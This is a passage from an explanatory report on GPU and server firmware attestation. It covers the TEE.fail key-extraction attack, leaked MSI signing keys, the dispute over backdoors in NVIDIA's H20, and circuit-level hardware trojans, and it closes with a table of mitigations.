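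The lock stops the driver from changing the firmware between the check and the run. But because of the order of the steps, an attacker could swap the package's contents before the fourth step if the driver can still reach the package while the monitor is hashing it. A working version should first copy the package somewhere the driver can't reach, as the H100's security processor does.

The version rule also has a mistake. It accepts firmware only if the firmware's version is higher than the counter, and then raises the counter to that version. At the next restart, the monitor would reject the same firmware because its version would equal the counter. The rule should accept equal or higher versions.

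Hasan tested FAARM only in software, on Google's Colab service, with an ordinary file standing in for the protected counter. FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 rollback attempts. Hasan says it also stopped firmware from being overwritten after the check, but gives no count for that test. Checking and locking took 1.56 milliseconds on average, but this is a poor guide to the speed of a real chip. Hasan acknowledges that the design needs tests on hardware and that it fails if an attacker controls the secure monitor. Without a hardware lock, it also can't fully prevent brief tampering while the device restarts.

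### Signed reports that are false

#### Keys extracted from a server

Every remote check assumes that only the genuine device can use its signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how to break that assumption for some processors. Their attack, TEE.fail, is named after trusted execution environments, the protected areas that confidential computing depends on.

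The attack requires physical access to the server. The researchers placed a device between a processor and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. They built the equipment for less than $1,000. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recover secret keys from patterns in the recording.

The team recovered attestation signing keys from Intel machines. Someone with such a key can produce a valid report for a protected virtual machine that doesn't exist. The team also extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD processors, even with AMD's newest defence turned on.

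The team combined a false Intel report with a genuine GPU report, so that a customer would believe both halves of the system were protected while the host could read everything. It did this without extracting an NVIDIA key.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA said that physical controls, together with the protections from Intel and AMD, reduce the risk to GPUs.

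How much the attack matters depends on who runs the check. An operator that verifies its own servers in a locked building already controls who can touch them. A cloud customer is more exposed because the provider's staff have the physical access the attack requires, and confidential computing is sold partly as protection from the provider. The customer can ask how the provider restricts and records physical access, but has to take much of the answer on trust.

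The technique can steal keys that pass through ordinary memory. It can't steal a key that stays inside a separate chip, such as a GPU or the security chip beside a BMC, so it can't be used to forge most of the firmware reports in a cluster. Once someone discovers that a key has been stolen, the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. Until then, a verifier can't distinguish a report forged with that key from a real one.

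#### Leaked firmware signing keys

An attacker can use a stolen attestation key to sign false reports about a device, or a stolen firmware signing key to write firmware that the device accepts as genuine.

In spring 2023, a ransomware group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and computers, and published the files it had taken. Binarly found that the files included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is an Intel feature in which the processor checks the first piece of host firmware before running it. Intel responded that computer makers, not Intel, generate those keys.

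MSI could start signing new firmware with a new key, but it couldn't make machines already sold reject the old Boot Guard keys, because the processors' fuses hold those keys' hashes. Some newer chips store hashes of several keys, so the manufacturer can cancel one key and move to the next. This helps only if the thief didn't steal all the keys.

As with Supermicro's faulty signature check, the operator's approved list offers better protection here than the signature does. Malicious firmware signed with MSI's key would have a valid signature, but its hash would not be on any approved list. The operator can catch it if the hash comes from an external root of trust rather than from the firmware itself.

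### One company in every role

An operator that uses NVIDIA's remote service relies on one company for the GPU, its firmware and keys, the reference values and the verdict. A pass then means that NVIDIA's device matches NVIDIA's records. This is good evidence that an outside attacker hasn't tampered with the firmware, but no evidence that NVIDIA, a dishonest employee with enough access, or a government that could force the company to cooperate hasn't done so, because any of them could change the firmware and the reference values together.

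This concern became public in 2025 over the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to include tracking features. It also said US AI experts had called NVIDIA's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

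NVIDIA denied the allegation and said its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later David Reber, the company's chief security officer, wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers would try to use them.

Independent tests could settle part of this dispute. An outside laboratory could run H20s on an isolated network and record every message they sent. Unexplained messages giving the chip's location would support the regulator. Researchers could also examine the firmware, ideally with NVIDIA's source code, and rebuild it to check that it matches the version on the chip. Finding a shutdown command in the firmware would settle the question.

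Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because a hidden function might wait for a secret signal. If the signal were a 64-bit number, a laboratory trying a billion values per second would need this long to try them all:

*2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years*

Testing a chip also can't rule out later changes by its manufacturer. Even if the H20 had no such function when NVIDIA sold it, whoever controls NVIDIA's signing keys could add one in a firmware update. The operator can limit this risk by deciding for itself when to install updates and testing them first on isolated machines.

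It can also limit the network. A remote shutdown command has to reach the chip, and a location report has to get out. Both have fewer routes if the cluster exchanges no messages with the manufacturer, though a timer or something in the data the GPU processes could still trigger a hidden function.

Other measures divide the roles among more people. An operator can run its own verifier and keep copies of old manifests, so it can detect changes to the values for a version already released. Operators can also compare the hashes they receive to detect a version made for only one of them. Open designs such as Caliptra let outsiders inspect the root of trust. None of these measures removes the need to trust the chip's manufacturer.

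### Altered circuitry

A firmware hash covers the stored code but not the transistors and wires that run it, so two chips with different circuits can run the same firmware and report the same hash. If an altered chip also calculates its own hash and signs its own report, its designer could make it report the expected hash whatever code it was running.

In 2013 researchers led by Georg Becker described a way to weaken a processor's random number generator without adding a transistor or wire. Their method changes the electrical properties of some existing transistors, which would still look normal under an ordinary microscope. The generator would pass its built-in tests, but an attacker could reduce the uncertainty in its output from 128 bits to, for example, 32. A key made from that output would have only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. This was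 a design study, and no one has publicly confirmed such a change in a data-centre GPU.

Inspectors can look for altered circuits by comparing a chip with its design. In 2023 a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this on four chips. It removed their layers, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. Software found 37 of the changes and missed three, all in the chip with the smallest features, which was made with a 28-nanometre process.

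A modern GPU such as the H100 would be much harder to inspect, because it has 80 billion transistors and is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres. The method also destroys the chip, so it can only test samples, and it requires design files that manufacturers rarely share. It would reveal a change made in the factory, but it would miss a backdoor in the original design because the chip would match the files.

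Counterfeits are a more common hardware problem. Osborne reports that fake chips are entering global distribution channels. Attestation exposes fakes that lack the manufacturer's key, but not an extra chip added to a genuine circuit board. Bloomberg Businessweek claimed in 2018 that Chinese agents had added spy chips to Supermicro boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the claim, and nobody has publicly shown such a board.

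For most operators, the practical defences are buying through known channels, checking shipments for signs of tampering, and comparing photographs or X-rays of sample boards with those of a trusted board. These catch added or substituted parts. For changes inside a chip, operators still largely have to trust the manufacturer and its factory.

### Which measures reduce each risk

| Failure | Check that misses it | Measure that reduces it |
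|---|---|---|
| Genuine firmware has an exploitable flaw | Signature and hash checks | Prompt updates, removing old hashes, restricted networks |
| Attacker reinstalls an old signed version | Signature check | Version counter in hardware, minimum version in the verifier |
| Bits flip in GPU memory | Start-up measurements | ECC, IOMMU, no sharing of GPUs between customers |
| Attacker swaps firmware after the check | Signature check on the first copy | Copying first, then checking and locking that copy |
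| Host's GPU driver is malicious | GPU's signed report | Separate measurement of the host's software |
| Attacker signs reports with an extracted key | Signature check on the report | Physical security, revoking the key's certificate |
| Attacker signs firmware with a leaked key | Secure boot and update checks | Approved hashes with an independent measurement, replaceable keys |
| Manufacturer is dishonest or coerced | Any check that relies on its keys and reference values | Source review, comparing hashes between operators, control of updates and network access |
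| Somebody altered the chip's circuits | Every firmware hash | Trusted supply chain, inspection of sample chips |
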